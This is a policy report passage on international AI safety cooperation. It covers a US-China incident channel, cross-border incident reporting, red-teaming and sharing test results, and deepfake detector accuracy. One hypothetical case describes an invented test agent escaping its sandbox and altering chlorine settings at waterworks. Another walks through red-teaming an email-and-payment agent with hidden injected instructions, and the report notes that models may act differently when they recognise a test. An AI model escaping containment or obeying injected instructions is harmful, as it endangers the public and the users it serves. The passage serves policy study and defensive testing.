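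In practice, however, trade negotiators on both sides had become the main coordinators of AI issues by May, according to Fudan University, which cited Reuters. The university considered this practical because the negotiators meet often and have stable contacts. Bessent's Treasury is a civilian agency, as IAPS recommends, but it does not test AI models. Officials who also negotiate tariffs may be tempted to make the channel part of a larger bargain.

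IAPS defines an incident narrowly, as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would keep out trivial cases, but it would also have excluded most of what happened in 2026, including the Medicare break-in and the false visa applications, neither of which called for a large-scale response. If the governments applied it to every message, the channel might carry no messages for years. The lower tiers would have to handle the smaller incidents that both sides could learn from.

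### Objections to the channel

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have not agreed on which incidents should prompt a warning or how to react to one. Karson and Koh agree that definitions are missing. They propose building a common template from existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework, and starting before the template is perfect.

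The first alert does not seem to need agreed criteria, because a government that wants to warn another can do so without a definition of an incident. Criteria matter more when no alert comes. If the two sides have never agreed on what deserves a warning, Chinese officials who discover an American incident on their own cannot tell whether the US government hid it or thought it too small to mention.

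Yuyuan Tantian's list includes consequences for a government that fails to notify, whereas IAPS wants no enforceable commitments. A voluntary channel is weaker but could start sooner, because penalties would require evidence that the other government knew about an incident and kept quiet, and neither country is likely to open its laboratories or agencies to that kind of inspection.

Some Americans worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. Karson and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it, and they see signs that both do. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model, because of what it could do in cyberattacks, seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI. Xi has spoken of losing control of the technology, and Chinese experts were also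 concerned about Mythos.

Events since then offer some support for this. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying US models, but Chinese officials still came to the talks that month. Greer had said that chip controls were not on the agenda. Xi also met Trump at the Shenzhen summit, although the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days earlier. So far, neither government seems to have made the channel depend on the chip dispute, though they have yet to show that a working channel exists.

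The most serious danger is that the receiver mistakes a technical accident for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent enters a Chinese power company's network. The American government could explain that this was an accident, but an attacker would send the same message. Still, the Chinese technicians may find the intrusion themselves, and without a message they would have only the American network address to judge by. An alert that arrives after they have found the intruder will look like an excuse, but an early one with details they can check, such as the times and the affected servers, gives them some reason to believe the explanation.

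Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold back even these. Each side can verify small exchanges, and a series of accurate messages about minor faults gives a duty officer more reason to believe the next one.

### One alert, hour by hour

Suppose Pellworth, an invented American developer, is testing an agent on 4 March 2027. The agent gets out of its test environment and changes the chlorine settings at two waterworks in Sichuan. The warning channel between the two governments follows the IAPS design and connects the State Department and CAISI with China's Foreign Ministry and Cyberspace Administration.

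| Washington | Beijing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 2.00 pm | Fri 3.00 am | Pellworth's engineers discover what the agent has done, stop it and save its logs |
| 2.40 pm | 3.40 am | Pellworth phones CAISI |
| 3.40 pm | 4.40 am | CAISI confirms the account from the logs; the State Department's duty officer agrees that lives are at risk |
| 4.00 pm | 5.00 am | The State Department sends a notification in English and Chinese |
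| 4.10 pm | 5.10 am | The duty officer in Beijing checks the signature, calls back on the agreed number and acknowledges the message |
| 4.45 pm | 5.45 am | The Cyberspace Administration phones both waterworks |
| 6.00 pm | 7.00 am | One plant finds the changed settings and switches to manual control; the other finds nothing wrong |
| 7.00 pm | 8.00 am | Beijing reports this and asks whether the agent reached anything else in China |
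| 9.30 pm | 10.30 am | Washington replies that the logs show no other Chinese site, and marks this as unconfirmed |
| Fri 10.00 am | Fri 11.00 pm | Beijing sends a network address from the first plant's records; Pellworth searches for it and finds a third affected waterworks, in Brazil |

The notification fits on one page:

- Event: an AI agent under test changed chlorine settings at two waterworks without authorisation
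- Places and times: the names of the plants and the local time of each change
- System: Pellworth's agent, with its version number
- Status: agent stopped at 2.00 pm Washington time; unknown whether the changed settings are still in place
- Request: check the settings by hand and keep all server records
- Next message: by 10.00 pm Washington time

The warning does not describe how the agent left its test, because the waterworks do not need that information and it could help somebody repeat the incident.

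Staff at the plants learn of the danger less than three hours after Pellworth does. If the State Department requested a call over the Defense Telephone Link at 4 pm on Thursday, the call might not take place until 4 pm on Saturday, which is 5 am on Sunday in Beijing.

The alert is partly wrong, because the agent tried to change the settings at the second plant and failed. The error wakes a few people early, but waiting until CAISI was certain would have left the first plant's customers drinking the water.

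The timetable is optimistic in giving American officials only 20 minutes to approve a message telling China that an American system has tampered with Chinese drinking water. Lawyers and the White House would want to see the message first. The two governments could shorten the delay by deciding in advance that a duty officer may send an alert whenever lives are at risk and inform ministers afterwards.

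Beijing's last message shows what a government that receives a warning can contribute. Pellworth had missed the Brazilian plant in its own logs and found it only with evidence from Sichuan. Neither side planned this as an equal exchange. Specific reciprocity would suit accidents poorly, since a government cannot know whether it will have an accident to report in return.

### Schemes with more members

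A channel between the United States and China does not include Brazil, so someone would have to warn the Brazilian government separately. Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would include more countries, but with looser commitments.

On 21 September, a group of leaders called for control of frontier AI models. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, but the call did not create an office to receive those reports. The leaders also asked United Nations members to consider an international institution.

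Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had endorsed the call, and he made a more practical proposal on 28 October at an online meeting of leaders that Finland and Norway hosted. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a voluntary trial in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures, including near misses. The participants would first agree on categories and the details to record, then look for a secure way to collect and exchange the reports. They would decide on a larger scheme only after seeing what went wrong in the trial.

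Wong starts with users because most information on the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Starting with users also lets countries without frontier developers contribute something of value from the beginning. But users seldom know why a model failed. If neither the United States nor China joined, the members would have many reports of failures, but none of their governments could demand the developer's logs.

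The pilot would also be slower than an emergency channel, and the Brazilian waterworks would need a phone call that same afternoon. Wong compared the pilot to the way aviation learns from incidents and near misses, which involves finding patterns over months.

Finland and Norway said experts from interested countries would continue the work after the meeting. They gave no timetable and did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted Singapore's pilot.

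Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, together with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. A developer could therefore warn the governments directly, without waiting for its home government to pass the warning on.

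It is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, though the declaration remains open to them. Australia is not one of the six countries either, so even if OpenAI had made the same promise before June, it might not have felt bound to warn the Australian government about the Medicare portal.

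## Red-teaming and the exchange of test results

Governments can also learn about a model's faults before it harms anyone, by attacking it themselves or reading another government's test results. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of public testing institutes that has run joint testing exercises since 2024. The published results are mostly about how to test and contain little about attacks that work on the newest models. Those results would be the most useful and the easiest to misuse.

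### A red-team exercise, step by step

Suppose a government institute wants to test Wrenmail, an invented AI agent that reads a customer's email and can pay bills from the customer's bank account.

The testers first choose a threat by deciding who the attacker is and what the attacker wants. Here the attacker is a fraudster who cannot log in to the account but can send the customer an email with an instruction for the agent hidden in it. A different threat, such as a customer who asks the agent to help with fraud, would need a different test.

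Testers then agree with the developer on how much access they will have. At the least, they can use the product as any customer would. They learn more if the developer also supplies a version without safeguards, because they can then tell whether the model is unable to do something harmful or merely blocked from doing it. The deepest access includes the model's weights, which lets testers examine the model's internal workings and retrain it but makes theft easier. Developers often reduce or remove safeguards for CAISI's national security tests, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

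The testers might next write 50 everyday tasks, such as paying a plumber's invoice, and plant a hostile instruction in a copy of each. They keep the clean versions too, because an agent that cannot pay an invoice at all would otherwise seem safe. The bank is simulated, so no real money moves if an attack works. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so the simulation has to be convincing.

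Human testers try out attacks, read the agent's replies and change their approach. Software then generates variations on the promising attacks and runs each variation many times, because the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time.

Before scoring, the testers decide what counts as a successful attack. They might record a full success if the agent sends the fraudster money, a partial success if it prepares the payment but stops to ask, and a failure if it ignores the instruction. They also note whether the agent paid the plumber. A second AI model often does most of the grading, and people check a sample.

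The institute then sends the transcripts, the model version and the settings to the developer's engineers so they can repeat the attack. After the developer changes the product, the testers try new variations of the attack, because a hasty repair may block only the exact wording in the report.

### Benchmarks and audits

A fixed benchmark tests every model with the same questions and scoring rules, so it is easy to repeat and good for comparing models. But a model that passes has resisted only the attacks in the benchmark, and its developer may have trained it on them. Red-teamers adapt their attacks to the model's responses, so they can find faults that nobody had thought of. Their results are harder to compare, because a low success rate may reflect the team's lack of skill rather than the model's resistance to attack.

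An audit checks whether a company has followed a rule or kept a promise. An auditor could check, without attacking the product, whether Wrenmail's developer ran the tests in its own safety policy and fixed the faults they revealed.

Much of the testing that governments have published together uses fixed sets of hostile tasks, so it is closer to a benchmark than to open-ended red-teaming. The network's best-practice document, completed in July 2026, excludes red-teaming and tests of agents. The network's members therefore have common guidance for the tests that are easiest to standardise, but not yet for the kind Wrenmail needs.

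### Why two teams get different results

The number of attempts can by itself decide whether a red team finds a successful attack. If an attack works on 1 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. A team that makes 100 attempts therefore has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one success. With ten attempts the chance is about 10 percent, and with 1,000 it is almost 100 percent. Even if two teams each make 100 attempts, there is about a 46 percent chance that only one of them sees a success.

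Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn from each failure. A report should therefore give both the number of attempts and the success rate per attempt. The single-attempt rate is a fair guide to accidents, but a determined fraudster can keep trying for as long as the service allows.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected a test of AI agents by members of the network. Two models each tried 79 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts per puzzle. One solved 45 of them on only some attempts, and the other did so with 39. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

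Prompts and settings also affect test results. One of the two models did worse when the testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while the other hardly changed. The network advises testers always to score models in the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary if they want to know the best each model can do. An institute that gives every model identical instructions may underrate models that respond poorly to them. An institute that tunes prompts and settings for each model should do so on one part of the tasks and report results only from another part, or it will overrate the model.

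In the hacking test, neither taking away a single tool nor doubling the amount of text that a model could read and write made a significant difference, although a more capable model might have made better use of the extra text. Faults in the test computers may have mattered more. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that had corrected the name would have reported a higher success rate.

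The effect of language depends on the model. In tests for fraud and leaks, Canada's institute found that the larger of two agents behaved acceptably in 57 percent of tasks in English and 47 percent in Farsi. France's institute found that the smaller agent behaved acceptably more often in French (35 percent) than in English (24 percent).

An agent can also score well on a safety test because it is less capable. Hidden hostile instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers suspected that the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

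The two AI models that graded the agents also differed from human graders, one in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent, depending on the language. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it because it had partly complied, while some of the AI graders passed it because it had not finished. Human graders disagreed with each other too, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity.

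### What the network has tested together

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network took its present name, which omits the word "safety", and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

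| Results presented | Leaders | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, San Francisco | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts, ability in several languages |
| February 2025, Paris | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages |
| July 2025, Vancouver | Singapore, UK | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking | Agents, with the fraud and leak tasks in nine languages |

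The San Francisco exercise was a pilot in which the institutes ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well their tools worked together. NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024) reports that even small differences in method affected the results.

For the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Results for every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. The models were best at refusing to help with intellectual property violations and worst at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards.

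Native speakers noticed two patterns that a translation program would probably have missed. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, it refused indirectly, since a direct refusal would seem impolite, so a grader that looked only for a plain "no" would have undercounted refusals.

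The agents in the Vancouver exercise scored much lower. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the fraud and leak tasks and the smaller one 14 to 35 percent, while the best results in the language exercise were about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, and the agents' scores do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

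These scores are also out of date, because the agents of late 2026 are far more capable. The lessons about method have lasted better. The network plans to work on guidance for testing agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The exercises come close to diffuse reciprocity, because nobody seems to have compared the value of different members' contributions, such as Kenya's tasks and Britain's results. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, wrote ten fraud tasks for the agents. Canada checked the Farsi, and Singapore ran the fraud and leak tests for everyone. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU AI Office was one of three members to run the hacking tests.

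The exercises were probably easier to organise because most of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. No member had to persuade a developer to grant access or reveal secrets. Cooperation on an unreleased American model would require members to be more willing to share.

The United States has played a smaller part since the pilot. It does not appear among the participants in the Paris or Vancouver exercises, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI wrote. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI (2026) said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

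Singapore has also organised more open-ended red-teaming. In late 2024 its media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, held a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. The participants wrote their own attacks and could recognise an insult to a local ethnic group that a tester in London or San Francisco might well miss.

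### Agreements between two governments

The United States and the UK signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that the two countries' institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model and considered exchanging staff.

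They soon went further and tested models before release. In November 2024 the two institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the British institute describing the work as "separate but complementary tests". In December US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1 model, which they had tested for abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development.

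Separate tests can be better than a single merged one because a weakness that both teams find by different methods is unlikely to come from a mistake in one team's setup. The two institutes could test separately because the developers gave both of them access. Microsoft has since made testing agreements with each, described in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Most other governments have no such access and can only read what the two institutes choose to share.

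The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, the risks they pose and how to evaluate them. The two governments will send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", referring to their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

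The Five Eyes countries have decades of practice in handling each other's secrets, so Canada and the UK do not have to build a secure channel from scratch. But six of the network's ten members (France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU) are outside the alliance. If other members follow this example, the whole network could share methods while only the four Five Eyes members share the most serious findings.

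### What testers can safely share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that before the two institutes share something with the network, they consider whether sharing it would damage AI companies' trust in them and whether a leak would help a rival state or a criminal. On this basis, they can share evaluation standards and test software with every member by default, but should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and the results for released models. They should not normally give the network results for unreleased models or access to those models, though they might give them to a close ally.

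Canada's government takes a more open view. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from its innovation and industry department (ISED), says testers could securely send details of successful attacks to the developer and to government bodies such as the network's members. The difference may be partly because Thurnherr wrote for the two institutes with the most secrets to lose, while Canada would probably receive more information than it shared.

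Developers have drawn similar lines for biology, an especially dangerous subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts test results into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private. It would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe.

| What a government could share | Use to the recipient | Main danger | Suitable audience |
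|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, scoring rules and test software | Running comparable tests | Usually small, unless they show how to bring out a dangerous ability | Public |
| Task sets | Repeating the same test | Developers may train on them; some contain harmful knowledge | Samples for the public, full sets for trusted institutes |
| Summary results | Knowing which risks to prepare for | They can show rivals and attackers where to look | Public after release, with less detail on weapons and hacking |
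| Full attack details | Checking products at home for the same fault | An attacker can copy them | The developer first, then trusted institutes |
| Access to models | Running independent tests | Theft, or loss of the developer's trust | Institutes that the developer accepts |

If Japan's institute learns only that Wrenmail sometimes obeys hidden instructions, it cannot tell whether a similar Japanese product has the same fault. It could find out in an afternoon if it had the exact text of the attack, but a fraudster could use the same text to empty bank accounts. ISED compares publishing such material to handing the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook".

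Published task sets can also end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test without being any safer. ISED therefore recommends holding back a large share of the questions. Testers can still describe how they built the set and publish a few invented examples. They could also offer to run a secret test on another country's product and send back only the score, if that country trusts them with the product.

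Access to a model depends on both the developer and its home government. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

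### Telling the developer first

Staged disclosure reduces the danger by giving the developer time to repair a fault before more people learn about it. With Wrenmail it might go like this:

- 1 March: the institute sends the developer the full attack, and warns partner institutes that some email agents may make payments to strangers.
- 20 March: the developer releases a repair. The testers attack again and find a variation that still works.
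- 2 April: a second repair holds.
- 3 April: trusted institutes receive the full attack and begin to test products in their own countries.
- June: the institute publishes a summary without the text of the attack.

By April the attack no longer works on the product it was written for, so a leak would do much less damage. The early warning also helps, because a bank in another country can limit automatic payments without knowing how the attack works.

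The method depends on the developer acting quickly. The institute needs to set a date after which it will tell other governments even if the developer has done nothing. If an attack on Wrenmail also works on a competitor's agent, the institute should tell both companies before anyone else, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so the details of an attack on one may stay dangerous for years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

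### Testing practice between the United States and China

Bessent expects the AI dialogue between the United States and China to cover testing. In their article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two countries can do this without giving each other access to models.

Under their proposal, technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to explain how they test for three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They would also compare red-teaming techniques and safeguards. Neither side's adoption of a test would depend on the other's. Chip exports, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already refused a Chinese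 think tank's request for access to Mythos.

This plan is attractive because it needs very little trust. The United States loses nothing if American officials describe a good test for defective code and their Chinese counterparts ignore it. If the Chinese officials use the test, Chinese models may cause fewer accidents, including in other countries.

One objection is that testing practice and capabilities may not be separate. To find out whether a model can help attack a power grid, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques would help an attacker. Thurnherr adds that leaked results can point a rival towards promising research, and that work to make models safer often makes them more reliable too. The objection is strong for tests involving weapons and hacking, but much weaker for statistical methods, grading rules and tests of whether a model invents facts.

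Others think the plan does not go far enough. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to produce some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines and a way to manage crises. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that such steps must wait until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

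The talks could also fail because the wrong people attend. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Even if the right people attend, each side could hand over documents it had already published and keep its best tests to itself, and the other side would have no easy way to know.

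A shared exercise on open-weight models would make that harder. The two governments could take one American and one Chinese model that anyone can download, run the same harmless tasks on both, and compare the scores, much as the network did with Llama. If the scores differed, the experts would have to explain their prompts, settings and grading to each other. Each side would learn how the other tests models without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

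China might not be satisfied for long with an exchange of methods. Nearly all Chinese models are open, so American testers can already download them, while the best American models are closed. The World Internet Conference report, written largely in Beijing, calls for comparable evaluations and shared testing tools. It also calls for joint ways to check whether safety commitments are being kept, which would go well beyond exchanging methods.

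Researchers from the two countries have found it easier to agree. The report by Bengio and colleagues had more than 100 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes research on managing AI's risks as "often an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. But the contributors took part as individuals, and their governments may consider much more to be sensitive.

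## Deepfake detection and what states can share

People who make deepfakes to deceive or abuse others do not report them, so a government usually has to recognise a deepfake from the file itself before it can warn anyone else. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* estimates that people shared 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. No police force could examine so many by hand, so governments rely on detectors, which make more mistakes than their advertised scores suggest.

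### How a detector works

A detector learns from files labelled as real or fake. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, describe one they built at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They started with about 10,500 videos of people talking to webcams, half of them fake. Software cut out the speaker's face from five frames per second. A neural network classified each frame as real or fake, and the training program adjusted the network after its mistakes. A second network then processed the frames in order to detect odd movement from one frame to the next.

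The videos showed only about 200 people, so the network could have learned to recognise individuals instead of fakes. The researchers therefore tested it on people who did not appear in the training videos.

The finished detector gives each new file a score, for example from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the file is more likely to be fake. The user chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and treats every score above it as an alarm.

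The traces a detector looks for depend on the medium. Many image generators enlarge a small picture into a big one, which leaves faint regularities among neighbouring pixels. A face swap can leave a seam where the new face meets the original head. In video, lip movements may not match the speech, though newer generators have fixed many such faults. Richings and colleagues found that their video detector relied mostly on single frames. Audio detectors examine the sound wave, or how its mix of frequencies changes over time, for patterns that a human voice would not produce. These methods don't require a watermark or a signed record, so a detector can also check files whose makers want to hide their origin.

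### How to read a detector's results

The true positive rate is the share of fake files that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of real files that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging a file raises both rates, so a developer can catch more fakes by accepting more false positives.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. An AUC of 100 percent means the detector ranks every fake above every real file, and 50 percent is no better than chance.

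A tool with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold its maker has set. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 tools on 100 deliberately difficult images. A commercial detector from Hive had an AUC of 90 percent but flagged only 30 percent of the fakes at the standard threshold. It raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold would probably have worked better, but an official who used it as delivered would have missed most of the fakes.

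Accuracy alone can also mislead. In the same test, 79 of the 100 images were fake, so a program that labeled every image fake would have been 79 percent accurate.

### Tests on media from real circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfake detectors on media that people actually share, using 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and a free checking service had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors on this material was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on the academic test sets their developers had used.

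The best commercial tools correctly classified 78 percent of videos, 89 percent of audio clips and 82 percent of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which clips were fake. They estimated that trained analysts would be right at least 90 percent of the time.

Later work has narrowed the gap on this collection. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that more careful tuning brought a simple open-source detector to 81 percent accuracy on the images. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a product of their own company, BitMind, and reported an AUC of about 92 percent for images and 82 percent for video. But when they set the threshold to flag only 1 percent of real files, the product caught 58 percent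 of the fake images and 24 percent of the fake videos. These low figures are quite believable, because a company has little reason to understate its own product's performance.

In the broadest recent test, *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detection tools on 232 political images and 173 political videos, mostly from the United States. People had shared them online between 2018 and September 2025, and outside fact-checkers or news media had verified them as real or fake. The table shows the highest AUC in each group of tools.

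| Tools | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 12 academic detectors | 75% | 74% |
| 3 detectors from a US government programme | 57% | 66% |
| Commercial detectors (9 for images, 3 for video) | 96% | 78% |
| 10 general AI models that can read images | 97% | 85% |

The best commercial tools did well on images, but four of the nine were less than 65 percent accurate. All three that could check videos were less accurate than a program that called every video fake. The video tool with the highest AUC, again from Hive, missed 66 percent of the fakes at its standard threshold.

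The best general model was OpenAI's GPT-5. Paid general models can search the web, so GPT-5 may have found a fact-checker's article about a famous fake instead of spotting traces in the file. A search would not help with a video posted an hour ago.

Fakes from the newest generators are harder still to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 silent clips of people speaking in public. Nine detectors had an AUC of 44 to 70 percent in telling these clips from matching real ones, compared with 76 to 94 percent on an older set. Human viewers recognised 53 percent of the fakes. The fakes were not collected from social media, so the test shows what a forger with current tools could do rather than what most forgers do now.

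### Why the scores fall

Detectors go out of date quickly because each generator leaves its own traces. Richings and colleagues tested their detector on fakes made with techniques about six months newer than those in its training videos. Its AUC fell from 99.7 to 90.2 percent, and the share of fakes it caught fell from 98.7 to 64.2 percent. Some of the newer fakes were made by animating a single photograph, a type of fake the detector had never seen, so the six-month gap may not explain the whole drop.

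Compression removes some of the traces that detectors rely on, and social networks shrink and re-encode what people upload. Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that ordinary JPEG compression alone can significantly weaken detectors. Lin and colleagues saw little further effect on detection when they compressed their political images again, presumably because the platforms had already compressed them.

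Detectors are also less accurate on material that is rare in their training data. Chandra and colleagues retrained audio detectors on part of their collection and found that accuracy was still about 7 percent lower on speech in other languages than on English. Background music, which forgers often add, lowered it by 18 percent. Video detectors were 31 percent less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake.

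The effect of unfamiliar faces is less clear. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour for images, but the image detectors did so badly overall that a difference could easily have been missed.

Fresh training data helps deepfake detectors. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of their detector on fakes from recent generators. Between November 2025 and April 2026, its AUC rose from 84 to 90 percent for images and from 86 to 94 percent for video. The later versions had trained on other output from the same generators. A government would gain the same advantage if a partner sent it new samples.

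### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a government runs a detector on 10,000 files, of which 100 are fake. If the detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real files, it will flag 95 fakes and 495 real files.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake files | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real files | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
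| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or about 16 percent. The detector performs as specified, but there are 99 times as many real files as fake ones, so its small error rate on real files produces more false alarms than correct ones. With the BitMind detector's results for video (24 percent of fakes caught, 1 percent of real files flagged), about one alarm in five would be correct.

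Alarms are correct much more often if somebody has already picked out suspicious files. If half of those files are fake, 95 percent of the first detector's alarms are correct. A government that receives an alarm from abroad therefore needs to know how the sender found the file, as well as the detector's score, threshold and error rates.

Suppose Poland warns Portugal about a suspected deepfake in which the Portuguese finance minister says that the banks will close on Monday. The warning may well be wrong if Poland found the video by scanning everything on a popular platform, but it is much more likely to be right if a bank's fraud team had already reported the video. Portugal can ask the minister whether she said it, which is quicker and more reliable than any detector. The warning is still valuable because Portugal might otherwise not hear of the video until queues form outside the banks.

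An unconfirmed alarm is enough reason to make that call, but not to order platforms to delete the video or to accuse another state of making it.

A second detector can help with cases that are harder to check. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 78 percent of the files that both flagged would be fake. But detectors trained on the same samples tend to make the same mistakes, and if Portugal runs a copy of Poland's detector, it will get the same result. Governments that want to check the files each other's detectors flag therefore have a reason to keep those detectors somewhat different.

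### What states can exchange

Samples are probably the most useful thing for states to share, because new fakes keep detectors current. Poorer states can contribute them too. Kenya may not be able to match an American laboratory's computers, but it can supply cloned voices in Swahili and genuine recordings from ordinary Kenyan phones, subject to privacy limits on sending them abroad. Public examples of one government sharing its samples with another are hard to find.

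The UK's detection challenges come closest. The first began in May 2024 with more than 150 participants from government, policing, technology companies and universities, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024). The 2026 challenge combined benchmark tests with a live event in January, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Microsoft hosted the four-day event, and the more than 350 attendees included staff from INTERPOL and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Teams had to sort real, fake and partly altered recordings under time pressure. The scenarios covered victim identification, election security, organised crime, impersonation and forged documents.

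Officials from several countries worked on the same problems and may have learned which tools to trust. Other governments learned much less because the British announcements include no scores.

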